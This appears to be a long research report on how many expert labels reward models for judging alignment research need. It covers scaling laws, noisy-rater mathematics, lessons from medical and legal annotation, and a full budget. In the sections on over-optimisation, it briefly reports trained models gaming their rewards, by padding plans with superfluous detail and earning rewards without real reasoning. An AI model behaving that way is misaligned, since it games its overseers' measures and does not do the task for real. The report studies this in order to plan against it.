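In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions. Human labels were too expensive for a systematic study of how much data reward models need, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated its scores as correct and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, keeping 10,000 for validation.

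They then trained other reward models on different amounts of this data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A team therefore can't make up for a small dataset by training on it for longer.

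The figure of 2,000 applies to 2022 models trained on perfectly consistent labels. Human raters are less consistent, which raises the number needed, but newer models start with much more knowledge of research, which lowers it. For example, the Redwood team's judge learned a good deal from only 343 critiques.

### Training on results, journals and citations

Most recent projects that train models to judge research have avoided expert labels. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and labelled the one that won on more benchmarks as better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs raised its accuracy from about chance to 77%, on 1,585 test pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended. The same training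 raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, so the number of labels a project needs depends heavily on the model it trains.

An AI model extracted all of these pairs, and people checked only the test set. Wen and colleagues paid 16 students $5 per check, with penalties for making mistakes and bonuses for catching other people's mistakes. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of labels that reviewers found wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. Checking 1,585 pairs once at $5 each costs about $7,900, less than TASTE's raters would have cost for 92 pairs at $100 an hour.

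*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took its labels from public leaderboards. After training on 10,619 pairs, an open model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. The two studies used different models and test sets, so their similar accuracy doesn't mean that 6,000 and 10,619 pairs are equally useful.

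Experts might not have provided better labels for this task. Wen and colleagues asked 25 language-processing researchers to predict the winner in 45 pairs, with five researchers on each pair. The majority vote was right 49% of the time and the trained system 64%. The difference is seven pairs, and each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so this is only moderate evidence that the system is better. However, the experts showed no sign of being able to predict the results. Each prediction took 9.1 minutes, so getting one for each of the 6,000 training pairs would have taken 910 hours, and the labels might have been no better than guesses.

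The researchers matched the majority verdict on their pair 75% of the time, only slightly more than the rate of about 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The chance rate is this high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

The tier of journal that published a paper can also serve as a label. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read a short research pitch and predict which of four tiers of journal had published the work. They used 2,094 to 5,593 examples in each of eight fields. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55% to 85.5% across fields, compared with 25% for guessing. In management research, the best model reached 59%, and the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and board members reached 42%. This doesn't show that the models judge research better than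 editors do, because the models had trained on thousands of examples of the label used in the test, and a pitch that the editors rated highly may have been a good idea that ended up in a minor journal.

Citations give by far the largest training set, but most of its 720,341 pairs may have added little. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from 70,000 pairs to 700,000 helps about as much as going from 7,000 to 70,000. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without any training on the pairs, about a point below their best judge. The judge also learned something broader than citation counts, since training raised its accuracy at picking the ICLR submission with the higher review score from 76.8% to 88.5%.

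### Training on rubrics

A rubric can provide a training signal without anyone comparing two outputs. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used AI models to extract a research goal from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model being trained wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of the same model scored each plan by the share of requirements it met. The copy's scores were useful because it had access to the requirements, which were hidden from the model being trained.

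Goel and colleagues used experts only for the final test. Three experts each spent 45 minutes per goal comparing the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, give or take about five points, and judged 84% of the requirements to be necessary for a good plan. The 70% figure overstates the plans' value to a laboratory that must carry them out, because the experts found the trained model's plans more complicated and preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time.

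| Study | Source of labels | Amount of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Published benchmark results | 6,000 pairs | 77% correct |
| Mule and colleagues | Leaderboard results | 10,619 pairs | 77% correct |
| Gong and colleagues | Tier of journal | 2,094–5,593 pitches per field | 55–85.5% correct, choosing among four tiers |
| Tong and colleagues | Citations | 720,341 pairs | 82.7% correct |
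| Goel and colleagues | Rubrics that AI models extracted from papers | 6,872 research goals | Experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time |

### What this means for alignment labels

None of these sources can fully replace expert judgment of alignment research, where benchmarks are only proxies and many proposals have no publication record. Results can also be expensive if the experiments haven't been run yet. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experimental records that took over 171,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 66 hours per record. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each record costs about $130, which is more than an hour of a rater's time at $100 but buys an actual experimental result.

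A sensible plan is to start with a model already trained on cheap labels, then use expert labels to train it on what is specific to alignment. A reasonable starting assumption is 2,000 to 6,000 expert labels, based on Gao and colleagues' threshold and the smaller datasets in the table. For short proposals at TASTE's solo reading speed, with two readings per label, this would take 400 to 1,200 rater-hours. But the labels in those datasets were fairly consistent, and expert preferences between alignment proposals are much noisier.

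### From agreement to accuracy

A team without an answer key can't see how often its raters are right, but it can see how often they agree. Suppose that each of two raters picks the better proposal with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is:

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives:

2a − 1 = (2q − 1)²

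If the raters are better than chance, their accuracy is therefore:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

TASTE's agreement rate of 53% for solo ratings implies an accuracy of about 0.62. Its 68% for confident ratings after discussion implies 0.80.

Accuracy then determines how many labels the team needs. A rater with accuracy q does as well as someone who knows the answer with probability 2q − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin. That probability is 24% when q is 0.62 and 60% when q is 0.80. With n labels, the signal grows in proportion to n × (2q − 1), while random variation grows with the square root of n. The number of labels needed for an equally clear signal is therefore roughly proportional to 1 / (2q − 1)², which equals 1 / (2a − 1).

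| Agreement rate | Implied rater accuracy | Labels needed to replace one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.62 | 17 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 5 |
| 68% | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 77% | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| 83% | 0.91 | 1.5 |

A team whose raters agree 53% of the time therefore needs about six times as many labels as one whose raters agree 68% of the time. Near 50%, a small error in the agreement rate greatly changes the number of labels needed. TASTE's 53% comes from about 370 preferences, so its sampling error is about five points in either direction. At 58%, six labels would replace one perfect label. At 50%, no number of labels would be enough, because they contain no information.

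Solo rating can take fewer hours than rating with discussion, even when it requires six times as many labels. Baig and colleagues obtained about 370 solo preferences between proposals for the same question from 54 rater-hours, or 0.15 hours each. Discussion raised the total to 90 hours, and only 65 of the resulting preferences had strong confidence, or 1.4 hours for each of those. Multiplying these times by the numbers in the table gives 2.4 hours of solo rating, or 3.8 hours with discussion, to replace one perfect label.

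For training, then, the noisy solo labels may have been a slightly better use of raters' time. This depends on the 53% being right. If the true rate were 51%, the solo figure would rise to about seven hours, and discussion would take less time. The confident labels also cover mainly the clearer cases, so a model trained only on them might do badly on close decisions.

Noise makes tests larger too. If a model is right with probability t and the test labels are right with probability q, its expected score is:

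score = q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − t)

If labels are right 87% of the time, a perfect model scores only 87%, and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 72%. Estimating the model's true accuracy to within three points would then take about 2,000 pairs instead of 1,070.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The derivation fails if raters share a bias, because they will then agree on wrong answers. Imagine that one proposal in a fifth of the pairs looks impressive but has a hidden flaw, and every rater prefers it. On the other pairs, each rater is right 80% of the time. The raters' accuracy and agreement are:

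accuracy = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 64%

agreement = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 74%

The formula would turn 74% agreement into an estimated accuracy of about 85%, which is 21 points too high. With more labels, the reward model would learn more reliably to prefer flawed proposals that look impressive.

Experts seem to have biases of this kind. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse, and found that the complexity often misled the experts. A team can look for such biases by including some pairs whose outcome is already known, or by recruiting raters who learned the subject in different places.

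Variation in difficulty also makes the formula overestimate accuracy. If raters can only guess on half the pairs and are right 67% of the time on the rest, they agree about 53% of the time. The formula would then put their average accuracy at 62%, when it is actually 59%.

Two raters sometimes disagree because they want different things from research, and neither is wrong. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-computing researchers to compare research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. Pooling those two researchers' labels cancels out their opposing preferences, and collecting more labels from both will not reveal a right answer.

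Training a separate model of each rater's taste would avoid this, but the evidence that a few labels are enough is weak. Fan and colleagues started with a general model of scientific preferences and adjusted it using 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers. They scored it by the share of new preferences it predicted correctly, giving more weight to those the researcher was confident about. Adjusting the model raised the score from 0.680 to 0.693, a gain of about one comparison in the 70 tested. With a smaller underlying model, the score rose from 0.538 to 0.613. The adjustment may therefore help more when the general model is poor, but seven people are too few to be sure.

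A laboratory probably wants its reward model to reflect what the laboratory values rather than the average taste of whoever agreed to rate. It could state its priorities in the rubric, as TASTE did to some extent, or have raters score importance and feasibility separately and then weight the two scores itself.

### Why a model can use up its labels

Even accurate labels lose value as training continues, because of the over-optimisation that limited Ye and Benton's training runs. Gao and colleagues measured this effect by optimising against a small reward model trained on labels from a larger one. The larger model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first but later fell.

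The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which a research model writes n proposals and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows a curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) / n)

The quantity d measures how far the selected proposals have moved from what the research model would normally write. The constant α reflects how much quality the reward model can recognise, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

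| Proposals to choose from | True score of the one selected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 proposals is worse than choosing from ten. If more labels lowered β to 0.2, the best number of proposals would rise to about 1,400 and the best score to 1.25. The right number of labels therefore depends on how hard the team plans to optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier researchers often took the reward model as given and did not examine how much optimisation its preference data could support.

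Random labelling errors explain only part of the problem. If half of the variation in the reward model's scores is random noise, a proposal that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. Under this simple model, quality still rises with the score. If quality falls as the score rises, the reward model probably makes systematic errors that raise the scores of the selected proposals, such as overrating impressive detail. Averaging more ratings of existing proposals is unlikely to remove errors that appear only in new ones.

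Changes to the training method haven't solved over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model and found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A version of Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted the results of those methods well, and correcting for a bias towards length did not prevent over-optimisation.

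Rubrics have the same weakness. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the model that graded the plans kept giving higher scores throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's ratings no longer showed improvement. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised their scores, so Goel and colleagues used the version of the trained model from step 100. Mule and colleagues had a similar problem even though their labels came from actual results. When they tried reinforcement learning without first showing their model examples of reasoning, the model found ways to earn the reward without reasoning properly.

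A training budget should therefore include later rounds of labels:

total labels = first batch + number of later rounds × labels per round

Training for 1,000 steps on the schedule of Ye and Benton's smaller successful run would need 3,000 + 3 × 1,500 = 7,500 graded plans. If people graded them at half an hour each, this would take 3,750 rater-hours, or more than a year at 61 hours a week. A team with fewer hours could stop training earlier, or reserve some expert time to check whether the newest outputs are better than the previous ones. About 100 comparisons per check would detect a large change in quality but could easily miss a small one.

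### Changes in the raters' own judgments

Raters can also disagree with their own earlier scores. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in their own fields, then another seven, usually a few weeks later. One human-written idea appeared in both sets, which the researchers were not told. The correlation between their first and second overall scores for that idea was only about 0.59.

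The typical error in a single score was 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If one idea deserves one point more than another, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a researcher would rank the two correctly about 67% of the time. Comparing ideas side by side may be more reliable, because some of the error probably comes from how people use the scale on a particular day.

Most of this looks like noise rather than a steady change in standards. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. The importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility also stayed about the same.

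Zhang and colleagues also tested whether tuning a system to one round of ratings produces a lasting improvement. They adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round, then had it choose the AI-written ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better at first, but the gain disappeared after they subtracted each researcher's change in score for the repeated idea. The tuning may still have worked, because subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, and on average nearly three of the six AI-written ideas were the same in both rounds, which left little room for improvement. But the result does show that a team could mistake more generous raters for a better model.

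Raters' standards are more likely to really change over a year than over a few weeks. A new result can make a promising alignment proposal obsolete, and raters who have read thousands of AI-written proposals may tire of ideas they once liked. A team can check for this by mixing previously rated proposals into each new batch. With the noise Zhang and colleagues found, measuring an average shift to within half a point on their scale takes about 77 repeated ratings, or around eight rater-hours at six minutes each.

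## How medicine and law budget scarce specialists

Doctors and lawyers are also expensive and short of time, and machine-learning teams have been asking them to label data for at least a decade. Those teams had to decide which items a specialist should see, how many specialists should see each one, and when to stop. Several published enough figures for readers to judge whether their choices worked.

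### Test sets first

Doctors screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, by grading photographs of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a model to do this in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*. Over eight months, 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 photographs, giving each photograph three to seven grades. They gave about 528,000 grades in all, an average of 9,774 per person, although one grader gave 62,508 and half gave about 2,000 or fewer. For the two final test sets, the team invited the graders who had been most consistent when grading the same photograph again, and seven or eight of them graded every photograph.

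Gulshan and colleagues then checked how much of this grading they had needed. Training on fewer grades per photograph made little difference. But when they tested the same model against one grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5, its measured performance fell by 36%, entirely because of errors in the labels. They concluded that extra grading should go to the photographs used for evaluation.

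Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, took this further with 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists had already written reports on the X-rays as part of the patients' care, so the team wrote a program that searched the reports for 14 findings and used the results as training labels. Radiologists read X-rays for the project only to evaluate the model. Three read each of 200 studies (a study is one examination, sometimes with several images), and eight read each of another 500:

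200 × 3 + 500 × 8 = 4,600 readings

Reading each of the 187,641 training studies once would have taken about 41 times as many readings. In the larger set, the majority vote of five of the eight radiologists set the correct answer, and the other three were compared with the model. On three of the five conditions tested, the model beat each of those three radiologists but not the majority vote of the three.

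The free labels were worst where the radiologists had been writing for a different purpose. A phrase such as "unchanged appearance of the heart" is useful to a doctor who has seen the last X-ray, but a program can't tell from it whether the heart is enlarged. An alignment team could look for by-products of this kind, such as reviewers' notes from fellowship applications, but should expect similar gaps.

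### Sending on only the disputed items

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, enlarged the retinopathy training set to 1.67 million photographs, mostly with grades that a screening service had already recorded. They asked three retina specialists to label only 3,737 more, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used these to choose the model's design. Each specialist first graded the photographs independently, then the three discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed, a process called adjudication.

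They adjudicated a separate test set in the same way, and it contained 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. The table shows how many of these cases the graders found before discussion. The last column shows how many a majority of three would find if each person's errors were independent.

| Graders | Found by each person alone | Found by the majority of three | Expected if errors are independent |
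|---|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74–82% | 88% | 87% |
| General ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 84% | 85% |

The majority vote therefore helped about as much as expected from simple probability. The specialists' row somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the same three people decided the final answers. Even so, their majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases, which they found only through discussion.

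The adjudicated labels also affected decisions about the model. When the team measured detection of even mild disease against the majority vote, higher-resolution images seemed to improve it by less than 1%. Against the adjudicated labels, the area under the curve rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A team with only the majority vote might have dropped a useful change. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with a substantial improvement in the final model, but they also changed the architecture and added training data, so the adjudicated set's own contribution is unclear.

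Adjudication saves specialist time when ordinary raters can settle most items. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right on 49% of items and both are wrong on 9%, so they disagree on 42%. If a specialist who is right 90% of the time settles only the disagreements, the share of correct labels is:

0.49 + 0.42 × 0.90 = 86.8%

The specialist reads fewer than half of the items, and accuracy is only about three points lower than if she had read them all. But 16% of the labels on which the two raters agreed are wrong, and nobody rechecks them. Sending her a random sample of the agreed items is also worthwhile.

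Sending only disagreements to a specialist would save less of the specialist's time in alignment. Pairs of graders in the 2016 retinopathy study agreed 95.5% of the time. TASTE's solo raters agreed 53% of the time, so a specialist would have to read nearly half of the items. At the raters' implied accuracy of 0.62, 27% of the labels they agreed on would still be wrong.

### More items or more raters

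Suppose a team can afford 3,000 ratings from people who are right 70% of the time. It could get one rating for each of 3,000 pairs of proposals, or three for each of 1,000 pairs and take the majority. The majority is right if all three raters are right or exactly two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

The team pays three times as much per label for an additional 8.4 points of accuracy. It can get the same labels for less by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the result once two people agree. This takes an average of 2.42 ratings per pair.

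The last column of the table shows how many perfect labels each set is equivalent to, calculated as the number of pairs times (2q − 1)², where q is the accuracy of the labels.

| How the team spends 3,000 ratings | Pairs labelled | Labels that are right | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per pair | 3,000 | 70% | 480 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 1,240 | 78.4% | 400 |
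| Three ratings per pair | 1,000 | 78.4% | 323 |

For training, rating each pair once gives the best value as long as new pairs cost almost nothing, as they do when a model writes short proposals. If a new pair costs more than about 0.4 times as much as a rating, it is better value to add a third rater when the first two disagree. For example, a pair of experiment reports might need $260 of computing, while one rater could read both for about $190. The team would then get better value from more ratings of the reports it already has.

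Wrong labels may also harm real models more than the formula implies. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) deliberately mislabelled some images of handwritten digits. Relabelling old images became more valuable relative to adding new ones as the share of wrong labels grew. A team whose raters barely beat chance should probably try both approaches on a small batch first.

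A laboratory choosing which proposal to fund can't replace a hard pair with an easier one. If the better of two proposals is worth V dollars more than the other, using three raters instead of one is worth 0.084 × V. If reading the pair takes an hour and raters cost $105 an hour, the two extra ratings cost $210 and pay off when V is above $2,500. With senior researchers, whose time is worth $556 an hour, V has to be above about $13,200. Two four-month projects could easily differ in value by that much.

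If a team only wants to know which of two models is better, its test set usually benefits more from extra pairs than from extra ratings per pair, because random label errors hurt both models. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that evaluations with one rating per document were consistently more stable than those with two ratings for half as many documents. But a team that wants to know how accurate a model is needs more accurate labels, because wrong labels limit even a perfect model's score (here to 70% with single ratings and 78.4% with the majority vote).

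There is evidence that some tests need many more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number rises when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items, from 9 to 20 on a dataset about toxic language. People disagree about what is toxic, so a test may need many opinions to measure how much they disagree. People also disagree about research, but the middle estimate is 30 willing raters in a subfield, which is too few for 100 ratings per proposal.

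### Paying experts to write the criteria

Experts can also write rubrics for a language model to apply, as they did for OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build HealthBench, which covers 5,000 health conversations.

The physicians also had to help check the automatic grader. They gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 answers, using 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on a sample of 3,000 of these answers. The grader scored 0.707, where 1 means perfect agreement, almost the same as in OpenAI's original test.

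HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is much smaller and uses more expert time per case. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a medical benchmark that includes it. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, says that three or more physicians adjudicated each case over three phases of review. That is at least 1,575 physician reviews.

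In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had lawyers and law PhD students write model answers and scoring criteria for 872 questions about Chinese law. Three experts worked on each question, and each expert received $44–74 per question, depending on difficulty. The total was about $154,000. Only 649 questions made it into the benchmark, so the cost was about $237 per included question.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this method, cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones raised the accuracy of AI judges by about 27%. A cheaper compromise is to have experts correct a model's draft. In *ClinAlign* (2026), medical models trained with physicians' revisions of machine-drafted criteria scored higher on six of the seven reported measures than models trained with the unrevised drafts.

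This would suit the more predictable parts of alignment research. An expert can list in advance the controls that a good experiment on deception needs, and a model can then check thousands of plans for those controls. But experts can't easily write criteria for an idea nobody has had yet, so they would still have to read the most original proposals themselves.

### Choosing the items a model is least sure of

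Another way to save expert time is to use a model to choose what the experts read. If a team has 1,000 unlabelled pairs but only enough expert time to label 100, it can pick the 100 for which its reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. The model's predictions for the others are more confident, so in theory labelling them would improve it less.

The evidence that choosing the uncertain items works is weak. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this with a mixture of cheap and expensive labels. When cheap labels cost $0.50 each, it changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point at any budget from $17 to $4,097.

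In alignment, sending experts the proposals a reward model is most uncertain about could be worse than choosing proposals at random. The model may be uncertain about two proposals because they are equally good, in which case experts will be split too. This method also misses the model's confident mistakes, such as overrating proposals with a lot of impressive detail. A team that tries it should choose part of each batch at random.

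LexRubric instead used models to find faulty criteria. Large, medium and small models from the same family answered each question, and the question was flagged if their scores were clearly in the wrong order or hardly differed. An AI system then suggested repairs, and legal experts approved them. This saves experts from rechecking everything, but it assumes that the larger model gives the better answer. In alignment, a larger model might write a more persuasive bad proposal, and the check would then flag a sound criterion for marking that proposal down.

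Test pairs need more care, because results on unusually hard cases don't show how a model performs on ordinary ones. OpenAI chose difficult cases for HealthBench Professional, so scores on it don't measure a model's success rate on everyday medical questions.

### Stopping when the curve flattens

A team can test whether more labels are worth buying by training on subsets of the data it already has. Gulshan and colleagues trained models on random samples of between 208 and 103,698 photographs, and performance stopped improving at around 60,000. One grade for each of those 60,000 photographs and 4.5 for each of the 24,360 used for evaluation would have totaled about 170,000 grades, a third of the number they collected. They varied the number of photographs and the number of grades separately, so the combined saving is a guess. They thought photographs from new clinics might still help, so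 a plateau may only mean that the team needs different data.

Contract review looked very different. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *CUAD*, had law students find 41 kinds of clause in 510 contracts, which produced 13,101 labelled clauses. Each student first had 70 to 100 hours of training, and three other annotators verified each label. Hendrycks and colleagues value the dataset at over $2 million, based on this calculation:

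9,283 pages × 4 reviews × 5–10 minutes × $500 an hour = $1.5–3.1 million

They call their figure conservative, although it is above the low end of this range. The $500 hourly rate is what a large US law firm might charge a client, not what a law student earns. At $100 an hour, the same 3,100 to 6,200 hours would cost $310,000 to $620,000. Training 30 students would add 2,100 to 3,000 hours, which is a good reason to recruit a few people who will stay.

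Training on ten times as many contracts raised one model's score from 27.6 to 42.6 out of 100, and scores were still rising when the labeled contracts ran out. If that rate continued, doubling the dataset would add about 4.5 points, and each point would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours of work. Current models know much more law than those of 2021, so their scores would probably level off with fewer contracts.

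An alignment team can do the same after each batch of labels by training one reward model on half of the labels and another on all of them. The team needs a test set large enough to detect the difference. With 92 pairs, the curve could look flat while the model was still improving by several points per batch.

### What carries over to alignment

These methods work best when there is a right answer that more careful work can reveal. A biopsy or the later course of a disease can often settle a diagnosis. In the retinopathy studies, graders judged swelling near the centre of the retina from deposits visible in a photograph, but a cross-sectional scan could have shown the swelling itself. Anyone can check which state's law governs a contract by reading the relevant clause. But a proposal for detecting deception in future models may have no such check until long after the rating project has ended.

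The medical datasets relied on expert opinion more than this suggests. Gulshan and colleagues treated the majority view of ophthalmologists as correct, and they warn that their model may do badly on signs most ophthalmologists would miss. They wanted it tested against a standard that did not come from the same experts.

Much legal work has no simple answer either. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish finding a clause from advising a client about its risks, which depends on the client's business and appetite for risk. For *PLawBench* (2026), 39 legal experts wrote questions and answers for practical legal tasks. Because legal reasoning often has no single correct answer, the researchers prioritized sound analysis over collecting several labels for each item. They put 17 senior annotators in charge of validation, chosen because their work best matched the researchers' requirements. This should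 make the labels consistent, but *SoK* (2026), a review of automated legal grading, warns that agreement between judges does not show that their judgments are valid.

Adjudication may therefore achieve less in alignment than it did for retinal photographs. When a retina specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the final answer, the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%). Ophthalmologists who miss one can see it once someone points it out. TASTE's raters disagreed much more often because of different expectations or priorities than because of misreadings, and discussing priorities may only show who is more persuasive. In those cases, recording both verdicts would be better than insisting on one.

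Alignment also has fewer experts than medicine. A panel of 262 people, like HealthBench's, would require nearly a quarter of the estimated 1,100 people in technical AI safety. The busiest retinopathy grader handled 62,508 items. Rating that many short proposals at six minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

A laboratory can check some of its experts' ratings by carrying out a few of the proposals they rated. This takes a lot of time (Si and colleagues' 43 projects took about 4,400 hours), so the laboratory should choose the proposals carefully. It should include some that every rater liked, because an adjudicator who sees only disagreements will miss mistakes that all the raters made.

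## Working out a full budget

The example below budgets a year of expert ratings for a test set, a reward model that scores short proposals, and a reward model that scores full papers. All three draw on the same pool of researchers.

### Supply and demand

The 2025 headcount found about 600 people in technical AI safety. If a third of them are qualified to rate work in some part of the field, and each gives 5% of an 1,800-hour working year, the supply is:

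600 × 1/3 × 0.05 × 1,800 = 18,000 rater-hours a year

That means 200 people giving 90 hours each a year, or a little under two hours a week. The total of 18,000 hours is far above the earlier middle estimate of about 3,200 a year (61 a week), partly because that estimate covered a single subfield. The new figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that every qualified person takes part. If only a quarter of them did, each would have to give 360 hours a year, or about seven hours a week, to reach the same total.

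The budget allows one hour per pair of proposals, which is roughly TASTE's overall rate. It includes 10,000 pairs for the proposal reward model, more than the suggested starting range of 2,000 to 6,000, which leaves room for later rounds of labels. Each full paper gets three reviews of six hours each, based on the four-hour planning figure plus 50% for AI-written text.

| Project | Rater-hours | Share of one year's supply | At $150 an hour | At $556 an hour |
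|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set: 1,070 pairs × 1 hour | 1,070 | 6% | $160,000 | $595,000 |
| Proposal reward model: 10,000 pairs × 1 hour | 10,000 | 56% | $1.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Paper reward model: 5,000 papers × 3 reviews × 6 hours | 90,000 | 500% | $13.5 million | $50 million |

The $150 column shows what a labeling company might charge. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, $100 of pay would cost the client $150. The $556 column shows the value of the research that well-paid senior researchers would give up if they did all the rating during their working hours.

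Screening adds to these totals. If all 200 people take a five-hour test, screening will use 1,000 rater-hours, nearly as many as rating the whole test set.

Buying the entire year's supply at $150 an hour would cost $2.7 million, so a team with less than that would run out of money before it used up the available hours. A non-profit with $1 million, for example, could afford about 6,700 hours, enough for the test set and just over half of the proposal labels.

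A large laboratory runs out of expert hours before it runs out of money. Model developers paid Mercor about $559 million in the first half of 2026, or $3.1 million a day. At that rate, they would spend the $13.5 million for the paper reward model in less than five days, and $50 million in about 16. But the field would supply only a fifth of the necessary hours in a year, so the laboratory could spend only $2.7 million of its $13.5 million in that time.

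It could offer raters more. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* reports that Surge AI has advertised $300–500 an hour for management consultants and investment bankers, and up to $1,000 for partners in venture-capital firms. Paying $1,000 an hour for all 90,000 hours would cost $90 million, about what developers pay Mercor in a month. But each of the 200 qualified people would still have to rate for 450 hours in the year, more than a day a week. Their combined hours would equal those of 50 full-time researchers, a quarter of everyone qualified. Higher pay can bring in machine-learning researchers from outside the field, but they would need time to learn enough about alignment to judge it.

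### Changing one assumption at a time

The proposal reward model needs 56% of the year's supply in the main example. The next table changes one assumption in that example and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Main example | Range tried | Share of supply needed | Highest share divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 600 | 600–1,500 | 22–56% | 2.5 |
| Share who are qualified | 33% | 11–55% | 34–168% | 5 |
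| Working time each gives | 5% | 0.5–6% | 46–556% | 12 |
| Number of pairs | 10,000 | 2,000–34,000 | 11–189% | 17 |
| Hours per pair | 1 | 0.2–4.7 | 11–261% | 24 |

The low value for the qualified share is the middle estimate for one subfield, and the high value includes anyone with two years' experience. For working time, the low value of 0.5% is the nine hours that TASTE's raters gave, and the high value of 6% is roughly what the field would average if 40% of qualified people gave five hours a week. The number of pairs depends on how often raters agree. If a reward model needs 2,000 perfect labels, raters who agree 53% of the time would have to supply about 34,000. The hours per pair range from the time for two quick solo readings to the time TASTE took to get a usable pair of proposals on the same question.

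Hours per pair has the widest effect, but it can't really vary separately from the number of pairs, because the team needs more labels if they are quick solo ones. By the earlier estimate, replacing one perfect label takes 2.4 hours of solo rating or 3.8 hours of rating with discussion. Replacing 2,000 would therefore take 4,800 hours (27% of supply) or 7,600 hours (42%), a much narrower range than either row suggests.

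How much time each researcher will give therefore matters most. If each gives only nine hours a year, collecting 10,000 labels would take more than five years. The number of researchers matters least, and even 1,500 wouldn't be enough if each gave as little time as TASTE's raters did.

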